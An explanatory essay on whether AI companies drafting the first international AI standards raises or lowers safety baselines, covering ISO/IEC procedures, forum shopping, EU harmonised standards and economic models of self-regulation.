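# When companies write the first international AI standards: effects on safety

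## How a company's draft becomes an international AI standard

A technical standard is a published document of agreed requirements, methods or definitions. Standards cover, for example, screw threads and the position of the magnetic strip on a bank card. Standards bodies, the organisations that draft and approve these documents, have been working on artificial intelligence since the late 2010s. Companies supply most of the experts who draft the standards, and governments often adopt the finished texts in laws or purchasing rules.

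People disagree about whether that helps safety. Some expect the companies that write first to raise the rest of the industry to their level. Others expect them to set a low requirement early, which then costs too much to change. Still others think rivalry between states will decide the outcome. All three views depend on how a draft moves through a standards body and who can change it along the way.

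### What a standard can contain

Standards are voluntary by default. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) explains that a standard becomes legally binding only when a law uses it as its technical basis. A contract can also require the parties who sign it to follow a standard. A company can write and change its own policies alone, including the safety frameworks that AI developers publish, but the main international bodies call a text a "standard" only if it has won consensus and a recognised body has approved it. A company that turns its policy into a standard therefore gives up some control over the wording but gains some influence over its competitors.

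The content comes in five kinds, and many standards mix them.

| Kind of content | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What terms mean | ISO/IEC 22989:2022, on AI concepts, including bias and fairness |
| Interoperability | How systems connect and exchange data | ISO/IEC 19941:2017, on cloud computing |
| Test method | How to measure a property | ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024, which includes statistical measures of bias |
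| Management process | How an organisation must handle a risk | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI |
| Performance threshold | A measurable result that a product must reach | No AI standard, but the American four-fifths rule works this way: a group's selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's may indicate discrimination |

For safety, it helps to separate tests from performance requirements, which Fort (2024) groups together in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*. A developer can run every test in a test-method standard, record very poor results and still have followed the standard. Similarly, a management-system standard covers how the organisation deals with a risk, but not how safe the product must be. Only a threshold sets that directly, and thresholds are hard to agree on across borders. For example, one expert told Roberts and Ziosi, in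 *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, that a system built on the four-fifths rule would be illegal to deploy in the United Kingdom.

Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 people with experience of AI standards, write that companies agree on interoperability standards because these open markets to them. Standards on bias or safety deal with harm to other people, and companies generally adopt them only under pressure from a regulator or customer, or to protect their own reputation.

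### From proposal to publication

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) account for about 80 per cent of international product standards, by Büthe and Mattli's count. They handle AI in a shared committee, Subcommittee 42 of Joint Technical Committee 1 (SC 42). Its members are national standards bodies, such as BSI for the United Kingdom and DIN for Germany, with one vote per country and none for companies. It has 45 participating members and 25 observers, according to Roberts and Ziosi. The general rules are in the ISO/IEC Directives (2026), but the joint committee also has its own supplement (ISO/IEC 2024), so SC 42 may depart from the general rules in some details.

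Suppose a company that makes chatbots has an in-house method for testing whether they give out instructions for building weapons, and it wants that method to become the international standard. Only a national body, another committee, an outside organisation with a particular liaison status, or an office within ISO or IEC can submit a proposal. So the company's engineers go to their country's committee that follows SC 42, where they may well already have seats, and persuade it to put the proposal forward.

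The proposer must make every effort to supply a first working draft, or failing that an outline, and must nominate a project leader. Everyone else then comments on a text based on the company's method. Participating members normally have 12 weeks to vote on whether to start the project. Approval requires two-thirds of those voting, and in a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of the members in favour must also name experts to do the work. Abstentions do not count, and neither do votes against the project that lack a written justification.

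A working group then develops the draft. National bodies appoint most of its experts, who act in a personal capacity and do not officially represent their countries. The project leader, who may well be the company's nominee, normally leads the discussion. The committee may also appoint an editor, who keeps the text up to date and must follow the group's instructions. Both the leader and the editor must set aside any national position, but the clauses that require this do not mention an employer's position.

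When the working group agrees on a text, it usually goes to the whole committee for at least eight weeks of comment. This is the main opportunity for outsiders to change the technical content, and the committee must respond to every comment. The chair then judges whether there is consensus, which the ISO/IEC Directives define as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". Consensus does not require unanimity, and sustained opposition does not amount to a veto. The committee's leadership decides case by case which interests count as concerned.

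The draft then goes to enquiry, a 12-week vote open to every national body, including those outside SC 42. According to ISO, each country bases its vote on comments from companies and other groups at home. The draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes go against it. A vote against counts only if it comes with technical comments. If all 45 participating members of SC 42 voted and nobody else did, the draft could pass with eleven votes against but would fail with twelve. Abstentions don't count here either, so they give more weight to the members that do vote. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that members from the Global South often abstain.

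A draft that passes without technical changes can go straight to publication. Otherwise it may go to a final six-week vote under the same thresholds, during which nobody may change the technical content. ISO standards take 18 months to three years to develop, and a project that has not reached the final vote after 36 months lapses unless it gets an extension of up to a year.

Company employees can write the early drafts, but countries vote on them. The early stages matter a good deal because, as Büthe and Mattli point out, the procedures do not let a committee return to technical issues it settled earlier unless members reject the draft outright. If the chatbot company's method has no pass mark, somebody has to notice and make a technical case for adding one before the committee settles the issue. That takes time and practice. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees put the learning period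 at over 18 months. Another contrasted experts whom Big Tech pays to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society representatives who struggle to find five.

Large companies can also place experts in several national committees at once, which weakens the rule of one country, one vote. But interviewees described OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI as largely absent from the process.

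### Other routes

A company that doubts SC 42 will approve its draft can take it to one of the many other bodies that write AI standards. Choosing the body most likely to approve a draft is called forum shopping.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency made up of member states, but companies can join its standards work. Fort reports that critics say its procedures are too loose and let through weak or politically motivated proposals, and that some major American companies have dropped out. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association whose standards work has no national delegations. Fort hesitates to call it truly international because Americans make up a disproportionate share of the participants.

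Companies that form a private consortium can set their own terms of membership. Winn (2009), in *Globalization and Standards*, finds that consortia work faster than formal standards bodies, partly because they lack transparency and public accountability. Formal bodies with American accreditation must open their membership to all interested parties, prevent any one interest from dominating and hear appeals, all of which takes time. Two AI industry consortia, the Frontier Model Forum and MLCommons, already publish guidance and benchmarks that often serve as standards.

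Special procedures allow an external organisation to develop its own specification and submit it for approval as an ISO/IEC publication. Roberts and Ziosi warn that the lighter scrutiny under these procedures creates a risk of corporate capture.

A specification can also become a de facto standard through widespread use, without approval from a standards body. Büthe and Mattli give Microsoft Windows and the Blu-ray disc as examples. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) gives two examples in AI, the software libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch.

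### How a voluntary text gains force

Trade law gives international standards some of their influence. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base technical rules that affect market access on international standards where possible. Governments may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, and Roberts and Ziosi note that they do so in practice, but a government that wants a stricter rule may have to defend it. Roberts and Ziosi also write that ISO, IEC and ITU have formal recognition at the WTO, which gives their standards an advantage in trade that a consortium's guidance lacks.

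A Japanese ski standard from 1986, when the older trade rules applied, shows why governments wanted such discipline. Industry wrote it as a safety standard, and it kept foreign competitors out. A Japanese safety association adopted it at the request of the country's young ski industry, and no foreign manufacturer met it. The stated reason was that Japanese snow was different. Foreign makers had no seat on the committee. The association withdrew the standard after the American and European governments began a trade dispute, but by then the ski season was nearly over.

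Buyers also press companies to follow standards. Government agencies and other large customers can make compliance a condition of an order, and a supplier can prove it with an auditor's certificate. Liability adds to the pressure, because a shop that sells a gas stove without a common safety feature risks legal claims even if the shopper has never heard of the standard. It is less clear whether customers can push AI developers this way. A few companies make the leading models and a great many buy them, so few buyers have the bargaining power to dictate terms.

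Companies have the strongest reason to follow a standard when the law cites it. A statute can require a standard outright, but the European Union prefers to use harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission requests in support of a law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites one, anyone who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities take them to meet the legal requirements it covers. Companies can prove compliance in other ways, but following the standard is the obvious one. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these standards for the EU's AI Act, many of them based on ISO/IEC work. A phrase from a company's early draft could therefore end up determining what a legal duty means in practice.

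Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that adoption of international AI standards has been low so far, with ISO/IEC 42001 as an exception.

### First movers and latecomers

A first mover is the company or group whose draft is the first serious text on a subject, so others must amend it or compete with it. Mattli and Büthe (2003), in *Setting International Standards*, analyse the first mover's advantage as a coordination game. Two firms gain from sharing one specification, but each would prefer its own. If outcomes are ranked from 4 (best) to 1, the firm whose specification wins gets 4, the other gets 3, and both do worse if they fail to agree. A firm that commits early can expect the other to follow reluctantly, because 3 is still better than failing to agree.

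The follower also pays to switch. In their 2010 chapter, the same two researchers use the electrical plug as an example. Some countries' designs are less safe than they could be, but switching to a common design would require hundreds of millions of adapters and, eventually, new wall sockets, so countries keep their old plugs. This is called lock-in, where an early standard persists because changing it costs more than keeping it, even when a better one exists.

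In their account, who gets to be first depends less on state power than on how well a country's own institutions fit the international ones. European countries usually have a single national body that tells firms about international projects and forms one position. The United States has hundreds of competing bodies, which treat advance notice of those projects as a benefit for paying members. Other scholars, including the sociologists Thomas Loya and John Boli, had seen the committees as groups of engineers looking for the best technical solution, uninfluenced by commercial interests.

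Büthe and Mattli tested their explanation by surveying firms in the United States and four European countries, and received 1,385 responses. Among those who answered the question, 73 per cent of American firms and 79 per cent of European firms said that getting involved, and doing so early, was important or very important to changing a standard's text. By the enquiry stage, the last at which firms can affect the content, 83 per cent of European firms typically knew that a relevant standard was coming, compared with less than 70 per cent of American firms. A firm's size made no difference to its involvement once the researchers controlled for other factors.

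These are firms' own reports from 2001 and 2002, in industries such as chemicals, steel and medical devices. They are decent evidence that early participants shape the text, but they don't show whether those participants want more safety or less. A strict first draft would have the same advantage as a lax one.

Switching costs may matter less for AI standards, because one company's model seldom has to work with another's in the way a plug has to fit a socket. A poor safety test is probably easier to replace than a poor plug, at least until certificates, contracts and laws refer to it.

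### How to tell whether a standard raised the baseline

The safety baseline is the least that a product or developer must do on safety to meet the standard. A company-led text raised the baseline if it required more than most companies were doing when the committee wrote it. A standard that records usual practice may still make lagging companies improve, but it requires nothing new of the others. Comparing the text with the best practice known at the time shows how much the drafters left out. Comparing it with what public authorities had asked for is also useful, because neither the average company nor the best one set that benchmark.

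ISO and IEC standards typically come up for revision about every five years, according to Fort, though a committee can start sooner. If later editions add tests or thresholds, a modest first edition may have been a step toward a stricter standard. The absence of such additions shows lock-in only if a better alternative was available and nobody adopted it because of the cost of changing.

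## The case that companies writing first raise safety

On the optimistic view, developers who already take safety seriously can make their own practices the rule for everyone else. Cihon urged the leading AI laboratories to start doing this in 2019, when few of them took part in standards work. He first proposed a modest standard, a checklist for researchers to fill in before starting a project. They would record a precise specification of the system, their measures to make it robust and their methods for checking it. He conceded that the best practices of the time were tentative and incomplete, but called them "an improvement over a disregard for safety", and he thought such disregard was common among laboratories with large ambitions. Later standards could sort projects by risk, set precautions for each level and bring in outside certifiers.

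AI companies now make much the same case. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) urges frontier companies to agree on shared safety principles, and compares this to writing building codes and fire standards.

Supporters argue that developers know the technology best, that they can write standards faster than legislators can, that a common rule stops rivals from undercutting each other on safety, and that an international text reaches countries that have no AI regulator. The claim about undercutting matters most because only it explains why a company would accept a requirement that costs it money.

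### Knowledge and speed

Testing is the clearest example of why a developer's knowledge matters. Suppose a legislator wants to know whether a model can help someone break into a computer network. A tester who lets the model run code and gives it many attempts may find much more than one who only chats with it. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, from June 2026, lists what an assessment of a frontier model needs to disclose, including the model's access to tools, the methods used to draw out its abilities and the checks on the results. People mostly learn these details by running tests, but they don't have to work for a developer to do so. OpenAI credits government testers in the United States and the United Kingdom with concrete improvements to its systems.

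Cihon also favors standards committees for a practical reason, which is that members can help write the rules while keeping their research jobs. An expert who testifies to a legislature has limited influence on the law that follows, and one who joins a regulator has to give up research.

This argument depends on the companies' experts taking part. In 2019, Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations on the American committee that follows SC 42, and the British committee had none. By 2026, OpenAI listed SC 42 among the bodies in which it takes part.

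The claim about speed is weaker. *AI governance and standards* (2025), from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which represents businesses in more than 170 countries, argues that new standards take time but "can be more responsive than regulation". It also concedes that standards work is often slow compared with AI, and that standards are no substitute for governments. ISO standards can take up to three years, so a formal committee will not always be faster than a parliament.

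Roberts and Ziosi, whose paper comes partly from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argue that the formal bodies can handle only "trailing-edge" questions about frontier AI, meaning well-established problems on which experts largely agree, such as how a company should organise its risk management. "Leading-edge" questions, such as how to test the newest models, move too fast for a process built on consensus.

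Roberts and Ziosi propose dividing the work between the formal standards bodies and other organisations. For example, an ISO standard would set out the general process for evaluating a model, and a consortium such as MLCommons or a government AI safety institute would supply the actual tests. They prefer this to two alternatives. One is to let newer groups replace the formal bodies, as the Internet Engineering Task Force did for internet standards. But internet companies needed shared protocols for their products to work at all, and AI companies have no such incentive to adopt safety standards. The other is to speed up the formal bodies, but that could weaken the procedures that give their standards authority, and they would still be slower than a consortium.

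If they are right, the argument from speed mostly supports consortia. Consortia have fewer safeguards against domination by a few companies, yet they would often write the detailed tests that most directly determine how safe a model has to be. But their case study was fairness in language models, where people disagree about values as well as methods. Experts might agree sooner on how to test, for example, whether a model helps people make explosives.

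### Reach

A parliament's rules normally apply only in its own country, but trade rules and purchasing can spread an international standard to other countries. Multinationals can also spread it, because they often find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere. Several governments, including those of Brazil, India and Singapore, also refer to international standards in their own regulations. A country with no AI regulator could therefore get some protection from a standard that its companies adopted for business reasons.

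Cihon gives two precedents. By 2017, companies in 159 countries held nearly 40,000 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. ISO 14001, on environmental management, had more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, even though certification can cost more than $100,000 per facility. He thinks ISO 14001 spread good practice to middling firms but left the larger environmental problems unsolved. He expects AI standards to have similar effects.

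These numbers are impressive, but both standards are for management systems, so the certificates show only how widely a procedure spread. The trade rules cover only products and their related processes, so they would not spread a standard on how a laboratory conducts basic research. Yet some of the worst risks from a frontier model could arise inside the laboratory, before the company sells anything. Scholars also disagree about whether the rules apply to purely digital goods.

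### Why rivals might want a common rule

A company can gain by skimping on precautions because other people bear much of the harm from an unsafe product. Cihon models such cases as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

Two hypothetical developers, A and B, have competing models almost ready for release. Each can spend three months on safety tests ("careful") or skip them ("cut"). The numbers below are hypothetical profits, with A's first. Both companies do better when both are careful, because an accident at either one would frighten customers away from both.

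| | B is careful | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| **A cuts** | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

If company B is careful, company A earns 8 by being careful and 10 by cutting corners, since it gets to market first. If B cuts corners, A earns 3 by being careful and 5 by cutting corners. Either way, A earns 2 more by cutting corners. B faces the same choice, so both cut corners and earn 5, although each would have earned 8 if both had been careful. This can happen even if neither company is reckless.

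Now suppose that a joint standard requires the tests, an auditor checks every release, and some customers refuse to buy a model without a certificate. A company that cuts the tests loses those customers, which lowers its payoff by 4. It now earns 10 − 4 = 6 against a careful rival and 5 − 4 = 1 against a rival that also cuts them. A careful company still earns 8 and 3, so being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does, as it would be with any penalty above 2.

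If the auditor cannot tell whether a company ran the tests, nobody loses a certificate and the original table applies again. Both companies sign the standard and cut testing, and customers get a worthless certificate. If the auditor catches some cheats but not all, the expected penalty is the full penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. With a penalty of 4, the auditor has to catch more than half of the cheats to deter cheating.

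The penalty also has to reach companies that never signed. If it applied only to signatories, A could refuse to sign, cut safety and earn 10, while B kept to the standard and earned 3. Lost sales would penalize non-signatories too, because a company that never applied for a certificate has none to show customers. But few buyers of AI have the bargaining power to insist on one.

Economists have studied the same problem in other markets. Gehrig and Jost (1995), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation*, found that sellers may want to set quality standards for themselves and enforce them when buyers learn a product's quality only by using it. This incentive weakens as monitoring gets more expensive or the group grows. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, likewise concludes that industry associations may be important for keeping quality high where buyers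 can't see it in advance. Kranton also notes that American law mostly leaves regulating relations among firms to the government, while European associations have often been able to set standards and punish members who ignore them. American developers who jointly punished a rival for cutting corners might therefore get into legal trouble.

It helps that frontier AI has few leading developers, but monitoring is harder. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees worried that a certificate for a language model might lose its value soon after it is issued, because developers keep changing the model.

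The Appia Foundation is an attempt to build a system for checking whether companies conform to standards. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, launched it on 17 June 2026 with 13 initial members, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard and Siemens. Anthropic and Meta were not initial members. Appia will publish specifications in two layers, one with requirements and guidance and one on how to assess them. Evidence is meant to pass down the supply chain, so a bank that builds a loan adviser on another company's model could reuse the developer's evidence about the model and assess only its own additions. OpenAI says this work can help to develop "a critical missing trust layer", in which third parties do the checking.

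In the game, Appia could raise the chance of catching a cheat, but it doesn't supply the penalty. Nemko Digital, part of one of the founding members, explains that the members write the specifications and that meeting them does not automatically satisfy any law. Customers, regulators or insurers would have to penalize developers that fail. Another member, Armilla AI, hopes that shared criteria will let insurers price AI risk, so a developer with poor evidence might pay more for cover.

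### When buyers cannot judge safety

The game assumes that customers value the certificate. A model in Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) helps explain why they might, and why good sellers might want a minimum standard even without a race. It applies to any market where sellers know the quality of their product and buyers do not.

A small example shows how it works. Five companies sell one product each. "Value" is what buyers would pay if they could judge quality.

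| Seller | Value to buyers | Cost of supplying it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 42 |
| D | 80 | 65 |
| E | 100 | 90 |

All five products are worth more to buyers than they cost to make. But buyers can't tell them apart, so they will pay only the average value, which is 60. D and E lose money at that price and leave the market. The average drops to 40, so C leaves too, and A and B sell at 30. Buyers would have paid enough to keep the three better products on the market if they could have recognised them.

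Adding a minimum quality of 40 bars A. E and then D still leave, but the average value of B and C is 50, enough to cover C's costs. The total gain from trade (value minus cost) rises from 30 to 38. A stricter minimum can reduce the gain, though. A minimum of 60 keeps C and D in the market, with a total gain of 33. A minimum of 80 keeps D and E, with a total gain of only 25, because it bars sellers whose products are worth more than they cost.

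Leland's version has a continuous range of sellers. In the account on the blog Healthcare Economist, quality runs evenly from 0 to 1. R(q) is the cost of supplying quality q, and p is the price buyers will pay, given the average quality and the amount for sale. Sellers stay in the market up to the quality q\* at which cost equals price:

R(q\*) = p(q\*/2, q\*)

With a minimum of L, both the average and the amount for sale change:

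R(q\*) = p((q\* + L)/2, q\* − L)

In this setting, introducing a low minimum quality standard always raises total welfare. A minimum helps most when buyers care a lot about quality and keep buying even if the price rises, and when extra quality is cheap to supply.

Leland also concluded that an industry choosing L for itself would probably set it too high, because sellers who meet the standard benefit from the scarcity it creates. Suppose a stricter minimum makes the average product worth 2 more to buyers, while the shortage of sellers raises the price by another 5. Buyers pay 7 more for an improvement worth 2, and the remaining sellers count the whole 7 as a gain. They therefore have reason to keep tightening the rule after the public would want to stop.

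The minimum standard could also be too low, as the blog's summary ("too high or too low") indicates. The price depends on the least eager customer. If most customers care about quality much more than that one does, sellers cannot charge enough extra to make a stricter minimum worthwhile. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, confirmed that hidden quality harms markets but found that a minimum standard may or may not help. When he assumed that opportunity costs decrease, several of Leland's conclusions no longer held, including that licensing is always desirable.

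Leland's model of an industry that sets its minimum too high covers only the quality that buyers care about, which may leave out some AI safety risks. A bank cares whether its chatbot misleads borrowers, but it probably cares much less whether the same underlying AI model could help a stranger make a weapon. Developers would gain little from a high minimum standard for weapons risk unless a customer, an insurer or a law made them pay for that risk.

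### Raising rivals' costs

Scarcity also suggests a less flattering motive. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) shows how a dominant firm can profit by raising costs for every firm in its market, including itself. Suppose a new requirement costs the dominant firm $1 per customer and its small rivals $5. The rivals cut back, and the market price rises by $3. The dominant firm now makes $2 more on each customer it keeps. In general, the tactic is profitable if the price at which the firm can sell its old output rises by more than its own average cost. It is less profitable when customers readily give up the product as the price rises.

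Unlike a price war, raising rivals' costs through a standard doesn't require a firm to lose money first. Salop and Scheffman give the example of a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while being "virtually costless to the predator". Once a law or large customers require an AI standard, the cost per user could be much higher for companies with fewer users. A testing programme that costs $5 million a year comes to five cents per user for a company with 100 million users, and $100 per user for one with 50,000.

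Supporters can reply that a selfish motive may still produce a good rule. Cihon cites the chemical company DuPont. After the United States passed environmental rules, DuPont lobbied for a global agreement to ban ozone-depleting chemicals so that its foreign competitors would face similar regulation. Salop and Scheffman themselves acknowledge that customers can benefit despite a higher price if the change makes the product more valuable to them. The ICC argues that international standards lower barriers to entry for small companies by offering them a ready-made way to satisfy both customers and regulators. Appia's reusable evidence could cut that cost further for companies that build on someone else's model, but not for small developers that train their own.

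DuPont is a good example of a company spreading a strict rule, but American rules already bound it, so the example doesn't show a company volunteering for one. A rule can also hurt competitors without protecting anybody, as the Japanese ski standard showed. The objection is strongest against expensive requirements with doubtful effects on safety, such as extensive paperwork that only a large legal department can produce. It is much weaker against a test that catches dangerous models, even if some small developers struggle to pay for it.

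### What the case needs

Most of the conditions for the optimistic case concern enforcement, not drafting:

- The first text has to ask for more than most developers already do, or at least lead to a later edition that does. Cihon's checklist would be a poor place to stop.
- Outsiders must be able to check compliance on the model that customers actually use, and check again after major changes.
- Cutting corners must cost a company more than it saves, after allowing for the chance that nobody notices.
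- The penalty has to reach serious competitors that never signed, including foreign ones and those that give their models away. A company with no paying customers has no sales to lose.
- Somebody has to make developers pay for risks to people who are not their customers. Insurers might do part of this, but for the largest harms it probably takes a law.
- The requirements that weigh most heavily on small developers should be the ones that reduce risk.

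## The case that companies writing first fix a low safety baseline

Critics of company-led drafting expect the first text to require little and later editions to add little to it. Much of their criticism concerns the European Union. The critics include the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), the law professor Karen Yeung and the consultant Patricia Shaw. They object first to who decides how safe AI must be. Economic models suggest why companies might set requirements too low, although several also suggest what would stop them.

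### Who decides how safe is safe enough

The AI Act requires companies to reduce the risks of a high-risk system, such as one used in schools or courts, to an "acceptable" level. It does not define "acceptable", and legislators left such details to harmonised standards. Veale and Borgesius (2021) studied the first draft of the law in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* and called standardisation "arguably where the real rule-making" would occur, since following a standard is cheaper and safer than interpreting the law alone. The draft also let most companies assess their own compliance. A group of companies could therefore write a lenient standard, follow it and certify themselves.

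Veale and Borgesius argue that even a technical safety standard involves a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and that the people at risk have little say in it. Consumer groups lack the money and experience for standards work, and the European Parliament has no binding veto over the standards. Courts might find that the Commission had unlawfully handed its rule-making power to private bodies. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) raises the same concern about the final Act and adds that small companies are also likely to lose out.

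The ETUC takes part in European standards work with EU funding but without a vote. Its representative, Natalia Giorgi, says in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* that leaving technical details to standards has some advantage, since laws would otherwise become even more complex. But she doesn't think private organisations should make decisions about fundamental rights.

*European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, from the University of Birmingham, describes Yeung and Shaw's proposal to keep the present system for interoperability and minimum levels of health and safety, where they think it works well. Where a standard affects groups with conflicting interests or attracts serious political disagreement, they want the Commission to preside over the drafting and issue "common specifications" instead. It isn't obvious which category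 frontier AI would fall into. Testing whether a model helps people make explosives seems to be a matter of minimum safety, but how long to delay a useful product for testing is a political question.

Some of this criticism has support inside the industry. Clark, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), which describes a "democratic deficit" in relying on industry for technical standards. The paper proposes that governments set the required outcomes, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents, and license private regulators whose services companies would have to buy.

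None of this shows that the standards will be weak, because an unaccountable committee could still write a strict one. The critics also need to explain why companies would settle on a low level of safety.

### Consensus and the reluctant company

Suppose five companies are drafting a standard on how many weeks of safety testing a model needs before release. Company A would accept a requirement of up to 10 weeks, B up to 8, C up to 6, D up to 4 and E up to 2.

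| Decision rule | Longest requirement that can pass | Companies opposed |
|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 2 weeks | None |
| The chair can overrule one company | 4 weeks | E |
| A simple majority decides | 6 weeks | D and E |

Under ISO's consensus rule, the result depends on how important E is. If E is a small start-up, the chair can probably declare consensus on 4 weeks. If E supplies half the market, the chair can hardly call its opposition unimportant. E then has what critics call a near-veto, and the requirement drops to 2 weeks even though the other four companies would all have accepted at least 4.

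Company A could also hold out and refuse anything below 10 weeks. But if the talks fail, there is no standard, and E can go on testing as little as it likes. A probably prefers a weak standard to none, so E has less to lose by waiting. E would have more to lose if a government credibly promised to impose 7 weeks whenever the companies failed to agree, and would then do better to accept 6. Yeung and Shaw's common specifications could serve as such a threat.

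Making the 10 weeks a recommendation is also an easy way to satisfy everyone, because E can then support the text without following it. An expert who works on both the international and the European committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO/IEC standards on AI often contained only recommendations because of lobbying by technology companies. "Requirements cost industry a lot of money," the expert said.

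Large companies can also make their own position look like consensus. Another expert described a meeting where seven people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant, said that companies submit their internal policies as drafting material. A company has less to change if the standard resembles its own policy.

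These advantages are greatest in the working groups. To block an ISO draft at the enquiry vote, a company would need to win over more than a quarter of the voting countries, which is much harder than stalling a discussion. Stalling also doesn't always favour the worse proposal. In a 1996 model by the economist Joseph Farrell, standard-setting is a war of attrition between two sponsors, and the better technology eventually wins, though vested interests delay the outcome. But both sponsors in that model want a standard, whereas a company that would rather have no safety standard gains from any delay.

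The number of companies on a committee does not show what its standard requires. In JTC 21, the European committee that writes the AI Act's standards, the Observatory found that companies and consultancies supplied just over half of the members it could identify. American technology companies pushed the committee to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, for the Act's quality-management requirements. According to the expert on both committees, JTC 21 instead agreed to go through it line by line, keep what fitted the Act and depart from the rest. The dispute over their proposal delayed the work by over a year, but the companies did not get the text they wanted.

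### Choosing a friendly standards body

Critics also fear forum shopping, in which companies pick the most lenient standards body. Lerner and Tirole (2006) modelled this choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* and reached a more complicated conclusion than the critics' fear suggests.

Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, give the basic version. A sponsor has a proposal, a standards body decides whether to endorse it, and users decide whether to adopt it. The users' benefit is:

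U = a + b + c

Here a is the proposal's known appeal, b is its hidden quality, and c is the value of any concessions the sponsor makes, such as free patent licences. The sponsor's profit, π, falls as concessions grow.

The sponsor first chooses a body and a level of concessions. The body then studies the proposal, learns b, and endorses the proposal if:

a + b + c + απ ≥ 0

The weight α measures how much the body cares about the sponsor's profit, so a higher α means a friendlier body. Users know how friendly the body is but never learn b. They adopt the proposal only if, given the endorsement, they expect it to be worth having on average. The basic model assumes that the sponsor can find a body with any degree of friendliness.

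Suppose b is equally likely to fall anywhere from −10 to 10, the profit is 4 and the sponsor makes no concessions. Each cell below gives the chance of endorsement, then the average value to users of an endorsed proposal.

| Standards body | Appealing proposal (a = 2) | Unappealing proposal (a = −4) |
|---|---|---|
| Cares only about users (α = 0) | 60%, worth 6 | 30%, worth 3 |
| Balanced (α = 1) | 80%, worth 4 | 50%, worth 1 |
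| Favours the sponsor (α = 2) | 100%, worth 2 | 70%, worth −1 |

The sponsor of the appealing proposal should go to the friendliest body, which is certain to endorse it. The sponsor of the unappealing proposal does best with the balanced body, because users know that the friendliest body endorses too many bad proposals and would refuse to adopt this one on its endorsement. In the full model, sponsors of weaker proposals choose tougher bodies and make larger concessions.

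Chiao and colleagues tested the model on nearly 60 standards bodies, mostly in information technology, telecommunications and electronics. As predicted, bodies friendlier to sponsors demanded weaker concessions, and the pattern was clearer in fields with many bodies to choose from. But the concessions were patent terms, which are very different from safety requirements, and the sample included only bodies that had survived.

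In Lerner and Tirole's model, a proposal that appeals little to adopters needs a tough body's approval before anyone will adopt it. A poor safety standard may not need that approval, because the adopters of an AI safety standard are mostly developers and their customers, and a lenient test saves them time and money. U leaves out other people who might get hurt. A lenient draft can therefore appeal to adopters, and its sponsor can take it to the friendliest body and concede nothing. This seems to me the strongest version of the critics' argument, though it goes beyond what Lerner and Tirole show.

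The danger is smaller when a bad test would hurt the adopters themselves, as a faulty diagnostic system might hurt a hospital. Governments can also limit which standards bodies are used. Corporate Europe Observatory writes that the Commission left ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, out of the AI Act work, reportedly because American and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

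### A weak rule in place of a strong law

Companies sometimes adopt voluntary rules to make a stricter law less likely, a tactic known as forestalling. Suppose a law would cost a company 10 and has a 0.5 chance of passing. The company's expected cost is 0.5 × 10 = 5. A voluntary standard would cost 3 and reduce the law's chance of passing to 0.1, so the expected cost would be 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 4. The company saves 1 by adopting the standard, even if it makes no one safer.

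*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) adds the public to this calculation. Getting a law passed takes time and money, so companies can keep people from pushing for one by giving them part of what they want in advance.

Suppose the law would replace the voluntary standard and be worth 10 to the public. A campaign costs the public 2 and raises the chance of the law passing from 0.1 to 0.5.

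| Voluntary standard | Does the public campaign? | Public's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 3 |
| Worth 2 to the public | Yes | 4 |
| Worth 6 to the public | No | 6.4 |
| Worth 1, but the public thinks it is worth 6 | No | 1.9 |

A standard worth only 2 does not prevent the law, because the public still gains by campaigning. With these numbers, companies have to offer at least 5 to stop the campaign, which leaves the public better off than fighting for a law would have. Thomas Lyon, who helped create the model, similarly argues in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003) that the public is unlikely to lose, because people who find the voluntary effort inadequate can still press for a law with the resources they have saved.

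In this example the public loses only when it overrates the standard. That exception is serious for AI because outsiders have trouble judging whether a developer's tests would catch a dangerous model. Lyon's reassurance also depends on people being able to act later, so it helps less if the harm comes suddenly or if the political opportunity to pass a law has gone by then.

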